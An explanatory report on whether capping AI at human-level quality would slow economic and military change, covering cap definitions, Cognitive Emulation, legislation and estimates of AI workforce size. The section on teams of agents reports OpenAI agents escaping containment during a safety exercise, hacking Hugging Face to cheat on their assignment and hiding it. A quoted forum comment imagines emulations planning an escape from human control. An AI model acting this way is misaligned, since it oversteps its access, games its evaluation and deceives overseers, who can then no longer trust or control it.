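# Whether capping AI at human quality limits the speed of economic and military transformation

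## Human-level caps on AI and the question of speed

A human-level cap on artificial intelligence is a rule or design that keeps each AI system at or below the ability of a capable human. It is a quality cap, which limits how well a single system can think but not how many copies run or how fast. Supporters mostly argue that it is safer, because people have long practice in predicting and restraining minds about as able as their own, and none with minds that are far more able. Whether it would also slow economic and military change is a separate question, because the owner of one human-level system can copy it, run the copies faster than any person thinks, and buy more computers with what the copies earn.

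Legislators have begun to draft limits of this general type. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom against superintelligent AI, which usually means AI far more able than people. One American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was introduced in September 2026 and is not yet law. It would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the bill would cap AI quality just below human level, a lower threshold than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

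Other people would let developers build AI up to human level but no further. Dickens (2026), who wants a pause as soon as possible, gives their two reasons in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. They think that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level, and that human-level AI will help with safety research. The second reason assumes that capped systems will do a great deal of work.

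### Cognitive Emulation

Engineers could also build the cap into the system. The main example is *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal that the London company Conjecture published in February 2023. Conjecture presented it as a step towards solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The proposal aimed for "boundable" systems, meaning that developers can predict what a system will be able to do, set an upper limit on that, and make sure it does not drift past the limit unnoticed.

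In Conjecture's view, large neural networks fail this test. Engineers add data and computing power, the network develops internal methods that nobody designed, and users find out afterwards what it can do. People discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, and planned to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it remained. Programs would follow the steps of human reasoning rather than simulate neurons, so that a chess program would play well for the same reasons a person does. Conjecture's check on whether a design qualifies was that replacing the people in any scheme with emulations should leave the scheme behaving much as before.

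Conjecture argues for human level on the grounds that people know roughly how human thinking goes wrong and how much damage follows, and that laws and institutions implicitly assume limits on what one person can do. A system within those limits fits the existing rules. This argument does not assume that humans are especially trustworthy.

Conjecture gave few technical details because it thought competitors were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gives somewhat more detail on construction. Engineers split a human task into explicit reasoning steps. For each step, they use the most specific module or model that can do it, and they use language models sparingly. The assembled steps form a "macro" that performs one human-level task, and a library of macros covers more and more such tasks. A person stays in the loop, reads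 how the system reached its answer and corrects it. Conjecture ruled out single models that learn a whole task end to end, as well as autonomous agents and swarms of them. With these limits, it promised useful general systems whose main remaining danger would be misuse, and it acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm with them.

There is some tension between this design and what Conjecture hoped to get from it. The February proposal describes bounded systems "vastly accelerating" alignment research. Systems no better than a capable researcher can do that only if they are very numerous, fast or cheap, since one such system working at human speed would add about as much as hiring another researcher. The benefit therefore depends on number, speed and cost, which a quality cap does not limit and the July ban on swarms would partly restrict.

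By late 2024 the emphasis on quantity was clearer. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases in a longer programme. Leahy and Alfour, two of Conjecture's founders, distinguish "horizontal" scaling, which adds more tasks of similar difficulty, from "vertical" scaling, which adds harder ones. They consider horizontal scaling very powerful even with the language models of 2024. They also expect emulated human thought to be extremely valuable, because the present economy consists of human thought. If they are right about its value, a cap at human level would leave most of the economic incentive to deploy AI in place.

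On LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* mostly doubted that Conjecture could build what it proposed. One called the proposal a wish, not a research agenda. Another thought such systems would be harder to build than unconstrained AI, and noted that the approach resembled ones that had failed before neural networks succeeded. A third liked the idea but guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning might become catastrophically dangerous in about five.

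One commenter observed that operators could run many emulations together at high speed, creating a smarter-than-average civilisation with thousands of years to plan an escape from human control. The commenter still thought this less dangerous than the alternatives, provided the emulations kept something like human values. Another objected that more human-like minds would add brainpower to the economy without changing its commercial and political pressures. Both objections hold even if Conjecture succeeds in keeping every system within human limits.

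### Systems that imitate people

AI might also stay near human level because of how it learns. A language model first learns to predict what people write, so a perfect learner would act as people do and, one might expect, be about as capable. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this idea to argue that such learners probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it to be an indistinguishable one. Cohen and Hutter limit the claim to imitation learners and think some other types of AI do warrant worry. Their conclusion also concerns only extinction, so it does not rule out a billion faithful imitators working in the economy.

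The human limit is approximate even for an AI that imitates people, and it is closer to the level of a good committee than to that of an individual. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess game transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. This happened when the model picked its most probable move, which averages away the separate mistakes of many players. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a larger effect in an artificial setting. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 percent of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest, and a model that learned from all of them answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The simulated experts made independent errors, whereas real people often share misconceptions, so the size of the gain probably does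 not carry over. A model can also draw on whichever expert knows a topic, or combine what several of them know. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that developers train models on nearly all written text, not just one person's, and then supply tools, speed and fast communication among millions of copies.

### Quality, speed and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide from the same year. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things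 that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

A quality cap rules out quality superintelligence and has no direct effect on speed or collective superintelligence, which come fairly naturally to software. Operators can duplicate a program as often as they have computers to run it, and electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire. (That does not make an AI think ten million times faster, since each thought may need an enormous number of operations.)

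Faster workers and more workers are not interchangeable either. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one person at normal speed. How much a large workforce can achieve depends on how well the work can be divided.

Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A very large or very fast group of human-level systems might design a system of higher than human quality, so whoever enforces a quality cap has to keep the research that capped systems make possible from breaking it.

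### How much change fits into ten years

The guide suggests studying how much economic growth would speed up if a huge number of human-level agents were merely added to the economy. Some economists and AI researchers think the result could be explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection*, a written debate from 2023, the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu use Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, which is at least ten times the average annual growth rate of the past century, for at least a decade. Output per person grew by about 2 percent a year over the twentieth century, which puts the threshold near 20 percent. Total output grew by nearer 3 percent a year, which would put it at about 30 percent.

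Compounding makes the difference larger than it looks. An economy that grows by 20 percent a year for ten years multiplies its output by 1.20^10, or about 6.2. At 2 percent a year, 90 years of growth multiply it by 1.02^90, or about 5.9. So ten years at the fast rate contain about as much growth as 90 years at the ordinary one (92, to be more exact). For any growth rate *g* over *T* years, the equivalent number of ordinary years is

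*N* = *T* × ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.02)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Years at 2 percent for the same growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 | 25 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 48 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | 92 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 132 |

Clancy notes that 90 years were enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The same growth in output might not bring equally deep changes in technology, and Clancy doubts that economists' models hold so far outside past experience. But elections, treaties and court cases would still follow the calendar. At 20 percent annual growth, the economy would grow as much in a four-year presidential term as it ordinarily does in about 37 years.

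At least one published scenario combines growth far above this threshold with a pause near human level. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview about the scenario, Plan A, describe a pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts, somewhat above a capable human. The systems resemble people but are cheaper and faster, and their population doubles once or twice a year. By 2032–33 output is growing by about 85 percent a year, equal to 31 years of ordinary growth, and governments ration computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. Plan A is a proposal, and its authors give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Still, it shows that people who favour a pause near expert level do not expect the pause to slow the economy much, and would add a separate limit on quantity to do that.

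If the number of AI systems and reinvestment alone can produce growth like this, capping the systems' quality might make them easier to understand and control, but it is much less clear that it would give governments more time.

On one view, large numbers of human-level AIs are enough for rapid transformation, because they can do the work that drives growth and their owners can keep making more of them. On another, extra copies add little if some essential work stays slow or scarce, or needs better minds rather than more of them. Besiroglu, who leans towards the first view, in 2023 put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy, who stresses bottlenecks, put it at 10 to 20 percent. They were not debating a cap, and their estimates concern AI that at least matches people.

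Someone assessing a proposed cap can first establish from its wording what it limits and what it leaves free, then estimate how many AI workers existing chips could run, where one AI worker is the computing needed to do the work of one full-time human. Growth models can then estimate the pace of change if those workers can pay for more AI workers, and the assessor can lower that estimate to account for tasks that stay slow. Research and physical production need separate estimates, because more AI workers may be a poor substitute for better ones in research, and because factories and robots take time to build. The next questions are what a large AI workforce would do for an army, whether a lead in computing power could become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and whether people could still supervise AI workers who far outnumber them. The final questions are whether a limit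 on computing power or on the number of AI workers would slow what the quality cap does not, and whether rival states could verify such a limit.

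## Specifying what the cap limits and what it leaves free

"Human level" is too vague to calculate with. People differ greatly in ability, and nobody is good at everything. The phrase also doesn't specify how long an AI may think about a task, or whether a thousand linked copies count as one system or a thousand. Before estimating a cap's effects, the assessor has to specify the person the AI is compared with, the set of tasks, the time allowed and what counts as one system.

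AI can outdo people along at least seven dimensions, and a quality cap clearly binds only one of them.

| Dimension | Does a quality cap bind it? | What happens if nothing else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Best quality on each task | Yes | Systems can become better than any person |
| Range of tasks | Only if the comparison is with one person | One system can have the skills of every profession |
| Speed | Only if the tests fix how long the system may think | A system can do a year's work in weeks |
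| Number of copies | No | The workforce grows with the supply of chips |
| Efficiency (work per unit of computing power) | No | The same chips run more workers each year |
| Memory shared between copies | Only if linked copies count as one system | All copies know what any copy has learned |
| Control of machines | No | One program can operate as many machines as its owner can build |

Range and speed complicate the cap because they affect quality. An expert in both patent law and surgery would probably notice things that a lawyer and a surgeon would each miss. Speed matters whenever a test has a time limit. If everyone gets an hour to write a legal opinion, a system that thinks ten times as fast as a lawyer can put ten hours of thought into it. That system might exceed the cap on a one-hour test but stay within it if the test allowed only as much thinking as a lawyer does in an hour.

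Copies of an AI can share memory, which saves a great deal of training. A firm that puts 1,000 employees through a 100-hour course uses 100,000 hours of their time. One AI can take the course in 100 hours and pass on what it learned to 999 copies, none of which has to be cleverer than an employee. Copies of a program with the skill of an average pilot can also fly a whole fleet at once, while a human pilot flies one aircraft at a time.

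The free dimensions multiply. If *C* copies each run at *S* times human speed for *H* hours a week, and a full-time person works 40 hours, the AI workforce is

*W* = *C* × *S* × *H* / 40

If 100,000 copies each run ten times as fast as a person, 168 hours a week, they do the work of 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week (100,000 × 10 × 168 / 40). Quality is not part of this calculation, but it determines which jobs the copies can do.

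Limiting every copy to human speed would not shrink this workforce much. Running a copy ten times faster takes roughly ten times the computing power, so the same chips could instead run a million copies at normal speed, which is again equivalent to 4.2 million workers. A speed limit would mainly slow work that has to happen in sequence.

### Three readings of "human level"

The cap could limit a system to the skill of the median person in each job. It could allow a system to match the top expert in each field. Or it could require that the best person at any task, however narrow, be at least as good as the system.

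The choice between a median-worker cap and a top-expert cap matters most for research. In the model in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. A median-worker cap reduces the share and leaves the hardest work as a bottleneck. Suppose a field employs 1,000 people, ten of whom do work nobody else can do. Under a median-worker cap, the 4.2 million AI workers can take over the routine work of all 1,000, but none of them can do what the ten do. Under a top-expert cap, all 4.2 million can do it, which adds 420,000 workers for each of the ten.

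Some well-known estimates hold only if the cap is high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, shortly after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. A median-worker cap would probably rule out those automated researchers, because leading researchers are far above the median.

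The rule that a system may never beat the best human at any task is in one respect the strictest of the three, because even a pocket calculator would break it. (Taken literally, "no better than any human" would hold a system to the level of the worst person at each task, which would make it nearly useless.) Developers would have to remove fast arithmetic, near-perfect recall and superhuman chess ability. If finishing sooner counts as doing better, they would also have to slow the system down to human speed. These changes would make each AI worker less productive, but the rule would still permit as many of them as the chips can run.

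The later calculations assume that under a median-worker cap, AI can do most ordinary jobs while people keep the hardest research, and that under a top-expert cap, AI can do all cognitive work. The strictest rule is close to the top-expert case, but with speed set to 1 and lower efficiency. "A capable human" lies somewhere between the median worker and the top expert, so it seems sensible to calculate both cases and see whether the conclusion changes.

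### Whether a team of agents counts as one system

Even if each AI agent stays within the cap, a team of them may do what no person could. Mathematics is a good test. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 five leading journals had accepted proofs written by software from the startup Axiom Math, in articles written by people. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes its computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by Axiom's count. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

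That is 625 pages a day. If "dozens" means about 50, each agent got through 12 or 13 pages a day, and the whole job took 1,200 agent-days, or a little over three years of continuous work for one agent. Whether the team satisfies a human-level cap depends on whether the rule applies to each agent or to the team as a whole. Trained mathematicians translate proofs into a form that computers can check, so each agent might well pass a quality test that ignored speed, but the team produced something that no individual could.

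However, about 100 authors wrote the original proof, mostly between 1955 and 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker describe it as a collaboration across countries and generations in which trust and consensus were important. An assessor could reasonably compare a team of agents with a human institution instead of one person. Axiom's team would then exceed the human level mainly in speed.

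Agents can do without much of that trust. Anthropic used dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. The agents proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform, describes a shared tree of mathematical statements that many agents could work on in parallel. The platform tracked which theorems depended on which. Since a computer checked each proof, an agent could build on another's result without judging the other agent's competence.

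It is less clear that organisation can replace insight, because the agents in both projects were following proofs that people had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same work, who thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do. In a discussion among users of Lean, the language in which such proofs are written, one participant had predicted that AI might soon do a decent job of formalising the classification (Lean community, 2024). The participant thought the proof was hopelessly long for people to formalise, but relied much less on advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's theorem. That makes the classification an unusually favourable case for a large team of moderately able workers.

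Whether many agents working on a problem will find the key idea depends on each agent's chance of finding it. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, and that a computer can check any answer. The chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. If each agent's chance is one in a million, 500 attempts give only a 0.05 percent chance. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same ideas, so 500 of them are less likely to succeed than 500 independent attempts. And many problems outside mathematics have no easy way of recognising a right answer, so the agents may find the key idea and fail to notice.

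Teams of AI agents can be dangerous without great insight. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders cited when he announced his superintelligence bill. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss such behaviour.

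The specification must therefore define "system". A cap on each agent does not restrict teams of agents. Treating all agents that share a memory, a goal or an operator as one system would restrict large teams, and would make the rule partly a quantity cap, a limit on how much AI runs.

### Abilities that already exceed the cap

By late 2026 AI had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still did worse than competent professionals at much other work. A cap at the level of the top expert in every field would require developers to withhold some abilities their systems already have. An average across fields would hide these abilities, since weakness at office work could offset mathematical ability far beyond any person's.

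Developers could train a model to decline work above the cap, but the ability would remain in the model and someone else might be able to unlock it. They could instead try to leave the ability out of the next model, but that may weaken other abilities, since mathematics, programming and careful argument overlap. A specification has to state whether the cap applies to what a system does in normal use or to what it could do after modest changes.

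### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act draws the line

In their early summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar chose the wider option by including a clause on easily modified systems. It is unclear from the summary whether running more copies counts as an easy modification. If it does, one human-level agent might qualify because of what a team of its copies could do.

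The threshold appears to have changed between the announcement and the bill's introduction on 23 September 2026. The summary's "match or exceed" wording covered human-level AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability. This later wording would exclude a system exactly at human level, as well as one that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at most other things.

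The second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary included overthrowing or undermining the US government. Groups of people have overthrown governments without superhuman intelligence, so this part could cover a large team of human-level agents that the comparison with human performance would exclude.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal department has staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Stan reports that the sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems. Congress Docket gives that bill's threshold as more than 10^26 operations,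 ten times as high. Training operations are easier to count than intelligence is to measure, but they are only a proxy for quality, and a fixed threshold admits better systems as training methods improve. Neither threshold limits how many copies a company may run after training.

The strictest part of the Sanders and Casar bill is probably its list of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists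 the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that simply automate the research. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, a cautious company would probably stay some distance below an unclear limit.

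The objection looks correct, based on the wording that Schlangen quotes. The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, since they want to stop the most advanced work now. However, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

The precursor clause would also ban most human-level AI, even though the later definition of superintelligence seems to permit it. The clause's list includes deception, hacking and speeding up AI research. An AI that matched the top expert in each field could do all of these, and an AI no better than the median worker could still deceive.

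Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill would still allow any number of human-level systems to do other jobs.

### A checklist for the assessor

- Write down the comparison person, the tasks, the thinking time and the tools allowed. If the proposal does not settle these, calculate for both a median worker and a top expert.
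- Decide whether the cap applies to one agent, to all linked copies or to everything one operator runs.
- For speed, copies, efficiency, shared memory and machines, look for a clause that sets a limit. Where there is none, assume no limit in the calculations.
- Check whether the cap covers abilities that a system has but does not normally use, and who would test for them.
- Apply the wording to current AI systems and list the ones it would ban.
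- Apply the same wording to a capable human. If it would ban the human too, the cap is below human level, whatever its title.

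## Counting the human-level workers that existing chips could run

If a cap doesn't limit the number of copies, the number of AI workers depends on the supply of chips. The estimate is the computing power available for running AI divided by the computing power needed to do one person's work. Published estimates range from about 100,000 workers for a single company to 8 billion for the whole world. Much of that range comes from disagreement about how much computing power one person's work takes.

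### The calculation

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses. An assessor can therefore convert chips into tokens, and tokens into working days:

*W* = (*F* × *u* / *c*) / *d* × 7/5 × *p*

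- *F* is the number of operations a day that the chips could perform at full load.
- *u* is the share of those operations that they achieve in practice.
- *c* is the number of operations per token.
- *d* is the number of tokens it takes to do what one person does in a working day.
- 7/5 accounts for weekends, when the AI works and most people do not.
- *p* is the share of attempts that succeed.

OpenAI in autumn 2025 is a good example because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the inputs to its estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed fleet as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). The table below takes one value from each of Epoch's ranges and adds corrections for weekends and failures.

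| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | 480,000 H100-equivalents | |
| Operations a day at full load | 2 × 10^15 a second per chip, for 86,400 seconds | 8.3 × 10^25 operations |
| Share achieved in practice | 12% | 10^25 operations |
| Operations per token | 500 billion | 20 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per human working day | 4 million | 5 million working days |
| Weekends | × 7/5 | 7 million workers |
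| Successful attempts | 50% | 3.5 million workers |

The daily token total already includes speed and night work, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. The earlier formula, *W* = *C* × *S* × *H* / 40, has separate terms for them because it starts from the number of copies running at once.

The owner can't simply use the idle 88 percent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that run out of memory while they still have arithmetic capacity and memory speed to spare. Agents make the shortage worse because each one keeps a long record of its task in memory.

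The 50 percent success rate is an illustration, and it assumes that a failure requires only the computing for another try. That is roughly true of software with good automatic tests. Elsewhere, a person may have to read every answer to find the half that are wrong. Long jobs are also more likely to fail than short ones. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job without error only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), compared with 82 percent for an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time.

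The same calculation gives about 600,000 workers if every input is at the unfavourable end of Epoch's range, and about 220 million if every input is at the favourable end. The number of tokens in a working day accounts for a factor of ten in that spread, and utilisation and operations per token account for a factor of six each.

A quality cap could raise the number of AI workers, because a company that isn't allowed to build better models has less reason to use its chips for training. Epoch estimated that only 44 percent of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were running models for users, while the rest were used for training and experiments. If OpenAI had moved all its chips to running existing models, it would have had 2.3 times as many AI workers.

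### Tokens in a day's work

Epoch checked its estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for outside developers brings the total to 20 trillion.

Converting tokens into a number of workers is much harder. Epoch first used the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. This assumes, without any particular reason, that a token of AI output is worth a token of human thought.

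Epoch's second method counts the tokens AI uses to complete a task. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. An eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the AI of the time could do, so it does not imply that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs.

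Older estimates often divided computing power by that of the human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would equal about 116,000 brains, or about one-sixtieth of Epoch's median. But the brain's computing power is uncertain, and an AI may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

For judging a cap, the task-based conversion seems the best of the three because it measures the work that the computing gets done. Its result still depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. An assessor would greatly overstate the workforce by assuming that an agent's working day uses about as many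 tokens as a chatbot's answer.

Raw token counts can also overstate how much work agents do. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading. So *d* should count the tokens that agents generate, with the compute for rereading counted separately.

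### Researchers

The same method can estimate how many AI researchers could run at once if AI matched the best human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that one leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

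The estimate starts from OpenAI's capacity alone, which is on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by this average gives 20 million researchers, and allowing a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The weakest figure in this estimate is the 500,000 tokens, which is how much models wrote in a run of up to eight hours. They may need more than that to match a top researcher's day. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as many tokens, the count would fall from 20 million to 200,000. That is still far more than the company's human staff, so under a top-expert cap the broad conclusion holds even if the token figure is much too low.

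### Agents that fit in the world's chips

Counts for one company leave out most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing power in 2025. According to the same listing, a newer Epoch report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2 October 2026), estimates that those chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models.

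*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's method, which starts from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce type that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch found that four chip designers bought over 90 percent of this memory by value in 2025, so shipments are a good guide to the number of AI chips. Epoch took projected shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips they could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

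Since the agents can run 168 hours a week, 33 to 171 million of them could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, enough to work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the 1.9 billion an upper bound.

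These totals include chips that manufacturers have yet to make. If the capacity shipped each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, which is about the recent growth rate for computing power, then 2025, 2026 and 2027 contribute in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 6.25, and the first two years make up 36 percent of the total. On that assumption, chips shipped in those two years could supply the hours of about 50 to 250 million full-time workers. Some of those chips are not yet installed in data centres, and many do training or other work. Li and Bye's revenue estimate assumes a conservative 20 percent share for paid use. Applying that share here leaves the equivalent of 10 to 50 million workers.

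The same hardware can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with the cheaper model as with the best models. If less capable models generally need less computing power, a stricter quality cap would result in more AI workers, each less capable. Capping AI at the level of a median worker might therefore barely reduce the total routine work AI could do, or might even increase it.

A headline number of copies can also hide most of the workforce. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, has a leading company running about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its computing power. Put through the earlier formula, that is 1,000,000 × 50 × 168 / 40, or 210 million full-time workers. (The scenario's systems are superintelligent, so a quality cap would forbid them, but the conversion works the same way for human-level ones.)

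### Karnofsky's count and what has changed

The idea of an AI workforce in the hundreds of millions predates ChatGPT. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

Karnofsky had to reason about a system that did not exist, using estimates based partly on the computing power of the human brain. Assessors can now measure how many tokens a model uses on a task and count the chips that could run it. They also know that the amount of computing a task takes can vary, since current models often do better when they use more tokens. And the industry has built large fleets of chips for serving customers, so there are chips available to run models even while training runs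 are under way.

The 2026 range overlaps with Karnofsky's number partly by coincidence. Karnofsky counted the copies that one developer could run, while Epoch counts the agents that could run on three years of the world's chips.

Karnofsky also defined his copies as human-level, while the agents of 2026 fall short in many jobs. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee. By that standard, the models supplied no complete workers for Epoch's jobs, however many hours they could run. The counts show how large the workforce would be if AI reached human quality without becoming much more expensive to run, which is what we need to know to judge a cap that allows AI to reach that level.

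| Estimate | Whose chips | Basis | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI | Computing power of the brain | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI | Tokens per software task | 2.4–24 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI | Speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI | Tokens per research run | 2–200 million top researchers |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | World, shipped 2025–27 | Agents on the best models | 140–700 million |
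| Li and Bye, 2026 | World, shipped 2025–27 | Agents on a cheap model | 8 billion |

### Growth of the AI workforce and the human one

The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion people and grows by roughly 1 percent a year, so it would take about 70 years to double. Total installed AI computing capacity has grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

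That average includes an early surge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
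|---|---|---|
| Human labour force | 1% | 70 years |
| AI computing power added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Installed AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity for running agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5 to 6 months |

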